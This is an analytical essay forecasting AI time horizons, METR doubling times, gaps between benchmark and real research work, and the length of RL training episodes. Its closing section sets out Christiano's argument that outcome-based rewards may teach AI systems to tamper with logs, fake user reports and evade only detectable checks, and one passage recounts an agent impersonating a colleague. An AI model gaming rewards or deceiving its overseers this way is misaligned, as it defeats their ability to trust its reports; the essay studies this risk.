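A constant doubling time is an assumption. METR compared its exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either for models released up to March 2025, but this can't rule out that growth has accelerated since then. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing. Tiny differences in the data would put its ceiling almost anywhere.

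One reason to expect acceleration is that the horizon has no natural upper limit. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a model that did better than people at tasks of every length could have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition, the task length at which the success curves of people and models cross. This length can be enormous because people also fail more often on long tasks. It is also very sensitive to how well people are assumed to perform. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance would move much less, from early to late 2026. The essay warns against treating horizons at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of how close models are to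 people.

Cotra's reason is more practical: long projects are easier to divide among people than short ones. A one-hour bug is almost impossible to divide, a month-long project is fairly easy, and people usually do divide projects that take years. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, some could manage the project while others did the work, and horizons would jump from weeks to almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would make many huge projects count as much shorter tasks.

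The argument with the most recent evidence is that AI now speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, summarises METR's findings about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of their own scenario. If better models keep speeding up the research that improves them, each doubling should take less time than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that simply extending this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

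Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the removed material also had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model, and they have not settled why it was wrong. The 3.6-month doubling time also already includes whatever help AI gave to the research behind today's models, so dividing it by 1.7 would count that help twice.

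The main argument for a slowdown is that the fast growth since 2024 may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it used only a small share of training compute, which can't continue. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. Increasing that part tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by more than five. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing power. One commentator who made this argument in early 2026 expected growth to return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate doesn't show that slowdown yet, but it could still happen in 2027. Automated research might also find ways to get more from the same computing power, which would offset some of the slowdown.

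Growth could also be slower outside the tests. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. If so, the doubling time for useful work is longer than 3.6 months, regardless of the test results.

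The shape of the growth curve matters more the further ahead the target is. Suppose the next doubling takes about 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Growth from November 2026 | Month (167 hours) | Year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | September 2027 | April 2029 |

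In the accelerating case, the doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. A gradual change of this size hardly affects when the horizon reaches a month. That date would slip to mid-2028 only if the doubling time returned almost immediately to the old seven months.

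## Adjusting from test tasks to useful work

At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would reach a one-month horizon on tasks like METR's in September 2027. Horizons are shorter on the work that companies and researchers want done, so adjusting the forecast requires estimating how much shorter they are and whether the gap is growing.

### Context, messiness and scoring

Unlike most jobs, a METR task comes with complete instructions and doesn't depend on anything outside it. A programmer at a company relies on earlier conversations, the team's unwritten habits and long familiarity with the code. METR therefore warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the project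 between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. The average task had 3.2 of these properties, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that messiness delays progress by a fixed amount without slowing it down. The evidence is weak for work like writing a research paper, because the tasks in the sample were much tidier.

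Automatic scoring misses other faults. Tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. On SWE-bench, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

How much such rejections shorten the horizon depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of one-hour tasks and reviewers accept half of the passing solutions. If rejections count as failures, its success rate is 40%, so its 50% horizon is under an hour. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the success rate could never exceed 50%, and the model would have no 50% horizon. But many rejected solutions may need only a few minutes of repair, and a company would still find them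 useful.

Outside software, the gap can be much larger. In a METR note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, how long a task takes a person doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. The price of a freelance programming job should roughly reflect the hours of work, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of such jobs, and Kwa doesn't know why.

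### Work that requires judgment

Some of METR's November 2026 tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models are improving, but from a much lower level than in programming. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

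In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a similar skill. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their judgments. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

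Poor judgment matters more in long projects than in short tasks because a bad choice of research question can waste a month. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

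The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, according to METR (2026). METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate this work, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

None of these results gives a doubling time for judgment. Reinforcement learning works less well on tasks whose success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, so progress on them could be slower than in programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

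### How horizons shrink at higher success rates

A model that fails half the time is of limited use for many jobs. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple way to estimate horizons at other success rates. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

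S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

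The horizon at a success rate p follows from the same formula:

T_p = T50 × log2(1/p)

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if T50 is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 98% | 0.029 | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts, and the difference is larger for the later models.

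| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at this ratio if T50 is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | any | | 3.1 | 8.7 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 6.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | little more than 1 hour | about 10 | about 2.7 hours |

Ord had data for only the first of these models and considered its ratio within the margin of error. The later ratios are harder to dismiss, although METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

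The model also fits people badly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting their own mistakes. He also suggests that the data may combine people of different ability, so the weaker ones fail early and the results on long tasks mostly reflect the stronger ones.

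Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an AI agent's results. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 47% on three-hour tasks and 34% on six-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant across the whole set, the six-hour figure would be 47% squared, or 22%. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon suggest a mixture of this kind. The failure rate could therefore be constant within each task but not across the whole set.

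At a 99% success rate, the estimated horizon depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. Ord's model turns a 27-hour 50% horizon into a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. METR's logistic curve gives 17 minutes with Sonnet 3.7's ratio and less than one minute with Opus 4.6's. Faulty tasks make the estimate even less reliable. Kwa notes that if 2% of the tasks in a test were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

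Ord calculated that, at seven months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay in his model is about 22 months. The delay applies to when people can rely on the models, but training can start earlier. In GRPO, a model learns from a task only if some of its attempts do better than others, so the most useful training tasks are those the model completes some of the time. The 50% horizon is therefore a better guide to training than the 99% horizon.

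### OpenAI's results on its own research

The best published evidence about real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). The company estimated how often its agents completed, without human intervention, the research tasks staff gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results for two ranges of task length, measured by how long the tasks take people.

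| Human task time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are messy tasks that somebody needed done, which makes them more relevant to the forecast than METR's. But staff choose what to delegate and presumably avoid tasks that seem hopeless, so the success rate across all research is probably lower. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may come from staff getting better at choosing tasks for agents, or staff may have started delegating harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

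Ord's model also underpredicts agents' success on real work. Squaring October's 46% success rate gives a prediction of 21% for tasks twice as long, but agents completed 35% of them. For March, the model predicts 5%, but agents completed 13%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would explain this, and OpenAI describes its agents' performance as uneven.

METR's logistic curve has a second parameter, so it can match both October results exactly. If each range is treated as a single task length at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points.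 The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of two or three hours. The October curve, extended to a task of three eight-hour days, gives a success rate of about 17%. An agent with that success rate can do some tasks of that length, but staff couldn't rely on it for any particular one.

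### A ninefold gap

OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so three hours is a reasonable round figure for their 50% horizon on real research. The best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, nine times as long. Using the curve fitted to both October results, the ratio would be twelve.

Much of this gap could come from how the two organisations count human time. METR's times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's are for its own researchers, who know the code and would finish the same work much faster, then OpenAI's agents may be about as capable as METR's tests suggest. A factor of nine is within METR's range of 5 to 18.

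If the gap stays constant, it delays every date by the same amount:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

A factor of nine is 3.17 doublings, which take about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about 22 months at seven. The table below gives the resulting dates, again counted from November 20, 2026.

| Target horizon | Tests, 3.6 months | Real research, 3.6 months | Tests, 7 months | Real research, 7 months |
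|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | January 2027 | January 2028 | March 2027 | January 2029 |
| Month (167 hours) | September 2027 | August 2028 | June 2028 | April 2030 |

Using a twelvefold gap instead would add another month and a half at the fast rate and three months at the slow one. Whether the gap stays constant matters more. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of messy and tidy tasks suggests that it does, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it is widening, since a doubling every five months is slower than one every 3.6 months. If the horizon on real research started at three hours and kept doubling every five months, it would reach a month in April 2029, eight months later than with a constant gap.

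### Naam's case for a much larger gap

Naam argues that the gap is many times larger than this and growing every month. He compares 80% horizons, using OpenAI's results and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For performance on tests, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, into an equivalent METR horizon.

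For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also makes the comparison with the best models available on September 1, whose converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply an 80% horizon on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October results gives 16 minutes, so Naam's low figure for OpenAI is plausible.

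Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The conversion does seem to make the largest ratios too large. METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and in its original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The corresponding 80% horizon would be between 4.5 and 6.8 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That range includes Naam's ratio of 33 but not the ratio of 133.

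Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratios are about four times larger when Naam uses the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which each use only one company's models. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI, so we can't rule out that Anthropic's models have a smaller gap between tests and real work.

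The third objection is that some delegated work can't succeed, perhaps because the idea is wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, but real work still includes them. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every task length, and they shorten horizons most at high success rates. If 20% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of the total, however short the tasks were. Leaving those impossible tasks out of the October calculation would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. Impossible tasks would then account for a factor of almost three in Naam's comparison, leaving a gap of about twelvefold.

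Much of the difference between a ninefold gap and Naam's 33-fold gap comes from the choice of success rate. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail at many short tasks but still complete a good share of long ones, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to hand over work unsupervised, while the comparison at 50% is more relevant to estimating when developers could start training on longer tasks.

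A gap that keeps growing would delay the dates more than a large but constant one. A constant 33-fold gap would delay them by only about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 35 months if they double every seven. But if the 80% horizon on real research grew only as fast as the two fitted curves imply, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it would double about every 19 months and would not reach a month until the 2040s.

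## Converting human task time into the length of a training episode

Because agents usually work faster than people, a task that takes a person a month might need an episode of only a day or two. But the episode could be much longer than the task if the result takes months to appear after the agent finishes.

### Four measures of length

Suppose an agent builds a reporting tool that would take a skilled person ten hours. The agent finishes in two hours. Ten minutes later, a program runs the tests and produces the reward. The attempt has four different lengths.

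| Quantity | In this example | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | 10 hours | A harder task |
| Agent run time | 2 hours | A slower model or slower tools |
| Steps and tokens | 300 commands, 800,000 tokens | Mistakes and repeated attempts |
| Span of consequences that the reward depends on | 2 hours 10 minutes | A later test |

The safety argument concerns the last of these, the incentivized episode. The time-horizon trend measures the first.

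Steps and tokens are a poor guide to the other three. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In Vending-Bench, where agents manage a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

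A single transcript can also be shorter than the episode. During a long attempt, an agent fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and must replace its history with a summary. It may also hand parts of the job to sub-agents with their own contexts. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba uses to train on such attempts. The system reassembles the pieces, selects up to five from each attempt, and applies the attempt's final reward to all of them.

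In a simulated business, a month of sales might pass in an hour of clock time, so the reward would depend on consequences a month away on the simulated calendar. The calculations below use clock time because it limits how much training a developer can do, but a model could conceivably learn long-range planning from simulated months as well as real ones.

### The conversion formula

The clock length of an episode has two parts, the time the agent spends working and the time it spends waiting on the world:

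episode length = human task time ÷ agent speed-up + waiting time

The speed-up is how many times faster than a skilled person the agent works. Waiting time includes delays during the task, such as a slow test, and any delay between the end of the work and the reward. With no waiting, the formula gives these lengths:

| Human task time | Agent twice as fast | Five times as fast | Ten times as fast |
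|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | 20 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Month (167 hours) | 3.5 days | 33 hours | 17 hours |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 42 days | 17 days | 8 days |

Part of the reduction comes from working around the clock. An agent that worked continuously at human speed would finish a month's 167 working hours in seven days. At five times human speed, it would need 33 hours.

The formula can also be used to find the task length that a given episode length requires. At a fivefold speed-up, an episode that lasts a week without waiting requires a task of 840 human hours, or about five working months. An episode of 30 days requires 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years. For any episode length, a fivefold speed-up raises the required time horizon by 2.3 doublings compared with an agent that runs at human speed.

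Recorded human times sometimes include waiting, which a faster agent can't shorten. Suppose a machine-learning task takes a person eight hours, including three spent waiting for a model to train. An agent that works five times as fast would do the five hours of active work in one hour but still wait three, so the episode would last four hours, half the human time. Dividing all eight hours by five would wrongly give 1.6 hours, which is less than the training run alone.

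### How fast agents work

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and it has less to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than people type it. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on the company that runs the model and on the software around it.

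Five is therefore a round number within "several" rather than a measurement, and there are reasons to think it could be too high or too low. METR's statement covers only successful attempts, but training also includes failed ones, and a struggling agent may keep going until it reaches its time limit. Since useful training tasks are ones the model sometimes fails, the average training episode could be a good deal longer than the speed on successful attempts implies.

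METR's tasks are also short compared with a month. The longest in its old suite took people up to 30 hours. Once the preparation is finished, about 1,000 runs done in parallel should in theory take roughly a day. This is a loose check, but it suggests that agents can't have been much slower than people on the longest tasks. We can't tell from the schedule how much faster they were. In some tests, comparing agents' times with people's means little because the rules fix the clock time. RE-Bench, for instance, has time budgets of up to eight hours.

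Training can make agents faster. MiniMax's *Forge* describes the Chinese company's first system for training agents, in which part of the reward depends on how quickly an attempt finishes relative to others. That time includes the work of tools and sub-agents, so the agent earns more reward by doing several things at once. If other developers do the same, a month of human work could fit into less than 33 hours. A project that ten agents can divide cleanly might take a few hours, though METR would not count such a project as a month-long task.

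### Where waiting can be cut

In software tasks, most of the waiting is for computers. Developers can shorten it by using faster machines, running tests in parallel, or running only the tests that a change might affect. AI research is harder to speed up, because a two-day training run still takes two days however fast the agent works. Developers can assign smaller experiments, but the agent may then learn habits that don't suit large ones.

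Agents that search the web provide the clearest example of cutting a wait. Such an agent may need hundreds of searches to answer one question. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues first collected the pages that an agent would probably look for, then had their model search these stored pages during training. The average time spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8 seconds, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52.

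They found that training on stored pages caused no loss of skill on the real web. The model answered 27.5% of questions correctly there before training, 35.4% after training on live searches, and 38.2% after training on stored pages. Stored pages also removed the search provider's rate limits, so the number of updates per hour kept rising as processors were added. With live search, extra processors eventually stopped speeding up the training.

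The 233-fold reduction applies only to waiting time. If an agent spends ten minutes thinking and writing, cutting its wait from 186 seconds to 0.8 makes the episode about 24% shorter. For a task of many hours, saving three minutes would hardly matter. The result is more useful as evidence that an agent trained in a simulated environment can perform well in the real one.

That success depends on the text of web pages staying mostly the same whatever the agent does. But a customer's answer depends on what the agent wrote, and a patient's recovery depends on the treatment. To replace the wait for either, a simulator has to predict how the customer or patient will respond. If it predicts badly, the agent will learn to exploit its mistakes, and finding those mistakes requires real outcomes, which take months to collect.

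In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thinks it unlikely that models will master everything people can put into a training environment but still be held back by a gap between simulation and reality. Millidge says reinforcement learning already produces some of the generalisation that would prevent this. If Millidge is right, simulated customers and markets might be good enough for much business training.

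Without a simulator, agent speed makes almost no difference to the length of an episode that has to wait for real-world results. Suppose a sales campaign takes a person 40 hours and the customers decide 60 days later. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, an episode rewarded by actual sales lasts eight hours plus 60 days. Doubling the agent's speed again would save four hours. Similarly, an episode rewarded by the result of a clinical trial that follows patients for a year lasts at least a year.

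When feedback is slow, a training episode could be long even if the work is short. An agent can write a sales email in a minute, but the email's effect on revenue might take a quarter to show. A developer could start training on that effect now, without waiting for agents to reach any particular time horizon. The trend in time horizons is therefore a poor guide to when long episodes might arrive for slow-feedback work.

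Developers can avoid the delay by rewarding the finished document instead of what happens afterwards. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning for finance, law, consulting and operations, on synthetic tasks such as writing a memo on a possible acquisition or a chronology for a lawsuit. No simple program can check such work, so the company designs a separate reward for each task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also describes rewards tied to the files an agent produces, in both office work and coding. An episode can then end when the agent submits the memo, long before anyone knows whether the acquisition was a good idea.

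### How many rounds of learning fit into a training run

Longer episodes give a model fewer chances to learn from experience. If it must learn from one batch of attempts before starting the next, the number of batches is the length of the training run divided by the length of an episode.

| Episode length | Successive rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 540 |
| 33 hours | about 65 |
| 7 days | 12 |
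| 30 days | 3 |

Alibaba's results give some idea of how many updates are useful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained the company's flagship model, Qwen 3.8, to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. Over 48 updates, its score on a test of this skill rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. If each update needed its own round of episodes, 48 updates would take 67 days with 33-hour episodes and almost four years with 30-day ones. A developer can also divide the attempts from one round among several updates. With three updates per round, the same training would take 22 days with 33-hour episodes and about 16 months with 30-day ones.

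#### Parallel attempts

Running more attempts in parallel covers a wider range of tasks and gives a less noisy estimate of which actions helped. But if a developer starts 10,000 month-long attempts at once, they all start from the same version of the model. If that version makes a planning mistake whose effects appear only in the third week, it may make the mistake in most of the attempts, and the developer can't see how a corrected version performs until the following month.

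Parallel attempts at a task also finish at different times, and methods like GRPO can't compare them until the slowest one ends. When Alibaba trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest of the 16 attempts at each task took 2.96 hours on average. Waiting for the slowest attempt made the effective episode about 50% longer, so a forecast based on the average attempt time would overestimate the number of training rounds.

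Training on whichever attempts finish first would avoid the wait, but it would distort what the model learns. MiniMax found that early updates would then come mostly from short, easy tasks and later ones from clusters of hard tasks, which makes training unstable. As a compromise, the company lets the trainer use any finished attempt within a window at the front of the queue, for example the oldest 30% of the batch. Quick attempts further back must wait until the slow ones at the front are done.

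#### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, the developer updates the model while other attempts are still running. Suppose a new batch of 30-day attempts begins every day. The developer can then make one update a day from day 30, for a total of 61 by day 90, compared with three if each batch had to finish before the next began. But 30 of the 61 batches began before the first update, so the original model started about half of the attempts used in training. A change in behaviour still takes 30 days to produce a reward, and only about three such cycles fit into the run one after another.

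Training on attempts by an old version of a model is less reliable than training on its current behaviour, because the model may no longer act that way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measure this as staleness, the number of updates between the version in use when an attempt joins the queue and the version that learns from it. In their system, the average is

mean staleness = φ + (μ − 1) / 2

where φ is the amount of extra work in the queue, counted in batches, and μ is the number of updates the developer makes before sending new weights to the running agents. With half a batch of extra work and three updates at a time, the mean staleness is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In the example with daily updates and 30-day attempts it would be about 30, or 20 times as high.

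The training procedure can partly correct for staleness. It weights each token by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the version that generated it. Alibaba caps these weights at five because a few very large ones could dominate an update. The correction becomes less reliable as the two versions diverge.

In QwenGyre, an attempt still running when new weights arrive continues with them. In a month-long attempt, the later actions would then come from an up-to-date model, but the early decisions would still come from the old one. The long-range effects of those early decisions are the reason for having a month-long episode.

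Better scheduling saves time. QwenGyre moves groups of processors from running agents to updating weights as attempts finish, then moves them back. It completed the flagship model's 48 updates in 75 hours, compared with 135 hours for a system with a fixed division of processors and 91 hours for one that switches all of them together. With the smaller model, QwenGyre made 12 updates in 16 hours, or one every 80 minutes, even though the average attempt lasted almost two hours.

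Better scheduling can't speed up training much further, because it reduces idle processor time but doesn't make an attempt finish sooner. In that run with the smaller model, all the weight updates were done while agents were running anyway, so the run's speed depended only on how long the attempts took.

Very long attempts also have to survive faults. Wang, Zhou and colleagues train their models inside commercial agent software such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and have no general way to save a live attempt and resume it later. Losing a four-hour attempt to a crash is a small loss, but a crash on day 25 of a month-long attempt could waste the whole attempt and possibly delay the others in its group. MiniMax built its latest training system so that a failure in one processor or one agent's environment no longer interrupts the run.

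### How long training episodes are now

Alibaba has published the most detailed figures. They come from training on the repository-building task, in which an agent may call its tools hundreds of times and process around a million tokens.

| Model | Average attempt | Tasks on which the slowest of 16 attempts took at least 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (122 billion parameters) | 1.93 hours | 9.5% |
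| Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | not stated | 61.1% |

Alibaba gave the larger model a longer time limit, but it still ran out of time more often. We therefore don't know how long these attempts would have lasted without the limit. An attempt that runs out of time can still earn a reward for completed work.

These durations are consistent with the assumed fivefold speed-up, but calculating the actual speed-up would require human times for the same tasks. At five times human speed, an agent would need 5.4 hours for a 27-hour task, the longest horizon METR has measured for public models, and Alibaba's long attempts are in the same range. The comparison is loose because METR measured a different model on different tasks.

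MiniMax gives only a range for its first Forge system, in which attempts lasted from seconds, for a simple request to another program, to hours, for long chains of reasoning. A single result could depend on thousands of actions. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 4, 2026) describes training at a scale of three trillion parameters, a context window of a million tokens and 10,000 processors. The company used this system for its M4 model, and used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pretraining compute for reinforcement learning. *Forge V2.0* mentions "ultra-long-horizon tasks" but doesn't give their length in hours.

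Episode length can't be worked out from context length either. At 100 tokens per second, a speed MiniMax quotes for M4, an agent would take 2.8 hours to write a million tokens. It could fill its context much sooner by reading long files, or continue for days by summarising its history. An agent that wrote continuously for 33 hours at that speed would produce 12 million tokens, so a month-long human task could require many summaries.

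Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest models, disclose less. They appear not to have published how their training attempts are distributed by clock time. Outsiders also don't know the time limits, the delay before rewards arrive, or how often one reward covers several attempts. Any of these could make the incentivized episode longer than it appears from a typical transcript. Knowing the average length would not be enough, because a small share of very long episodes might affect what a model learns even if most episodes are short.

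The published figures are well below the limits that Shah and Wiblin mentioned. A week is 42 times as long as four hours, or 5.4 doublings. Either the leading companies already train on much longer episodes than Alibaba does, or "a week at most" was a loose upper bound on episodes that usually lasted hours.

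## Whether long tasks require long rewarded episodes

The forecast's fourth premise is that developers who want agents to do month-long projects have to reward long attempts as wholes. If a model can instead learn such work from rewards that arrive within hours, time horizons could keep growing while training episodes stay about as long as they are now. If developers won't train on year-long trajectories, as Shah told 80,000 Hours, models will have to learn any year-long work in some other way.

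### Reasons to reward the final result

Some mistakes in a long task show only near the end. Suppose an agent is building a billing system, a job that would take a person a month. On the first day it decides to store each product's price without the dates on which the price applied. Every part passes its own tests, but near the end, refunds on old orders come out wrong, and the agent has to rebuild half the system. A grader who scored only the first day's work would have missed this mistake, whereas a reward for the finished system makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

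Good decisions can also look bad at first. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. If AlphaGo had been trained on such players' immediate scores for each move, it would have learned not to play this one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different reason for expecting rewards to depend on outcomes further in the future. In his example, a company that wants an AI model to write good code can evaluate the code without running it, after asking the model to explain its choices, or it can run the code and measure what happens in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, especially when the model is a better programmer than the people checking its work. But rewarding the measured results also favors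 code that hides problems, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports.

The company may discover the tampering weeks later, when customers stop coming back. It can then label those cases as failures and train the model on them. The model might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually catch. The second requires thinking weeks ahead, even though the company only wanted an hour's work.

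Christiano imagines that 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The short-term systems tamper when they get the chance, so later corrections penalise them and favour the long-term ones. If each round of corrections halved the ratio of short-term to long-term systems, the two groups would be equally common after about four rounds.

Companies may not fix the cause of such tampering, even though it harms them too, because retraining on the known cases is quick and makes the visible problem go away. A company that refuses to retrain this way may lose business to one that does. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. His argument doesn't depend on long tasks, because a model that only does one-hour jobs could still receive rewards that depend on what people find out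 a month later.

### The alternatives

At five times human speed, an agent would build the billing system in 33 hours. A developer could train the agent for such work in several ways.

| Method | What earns the reward | When the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | The finished system passes its tests | After 33 hours |
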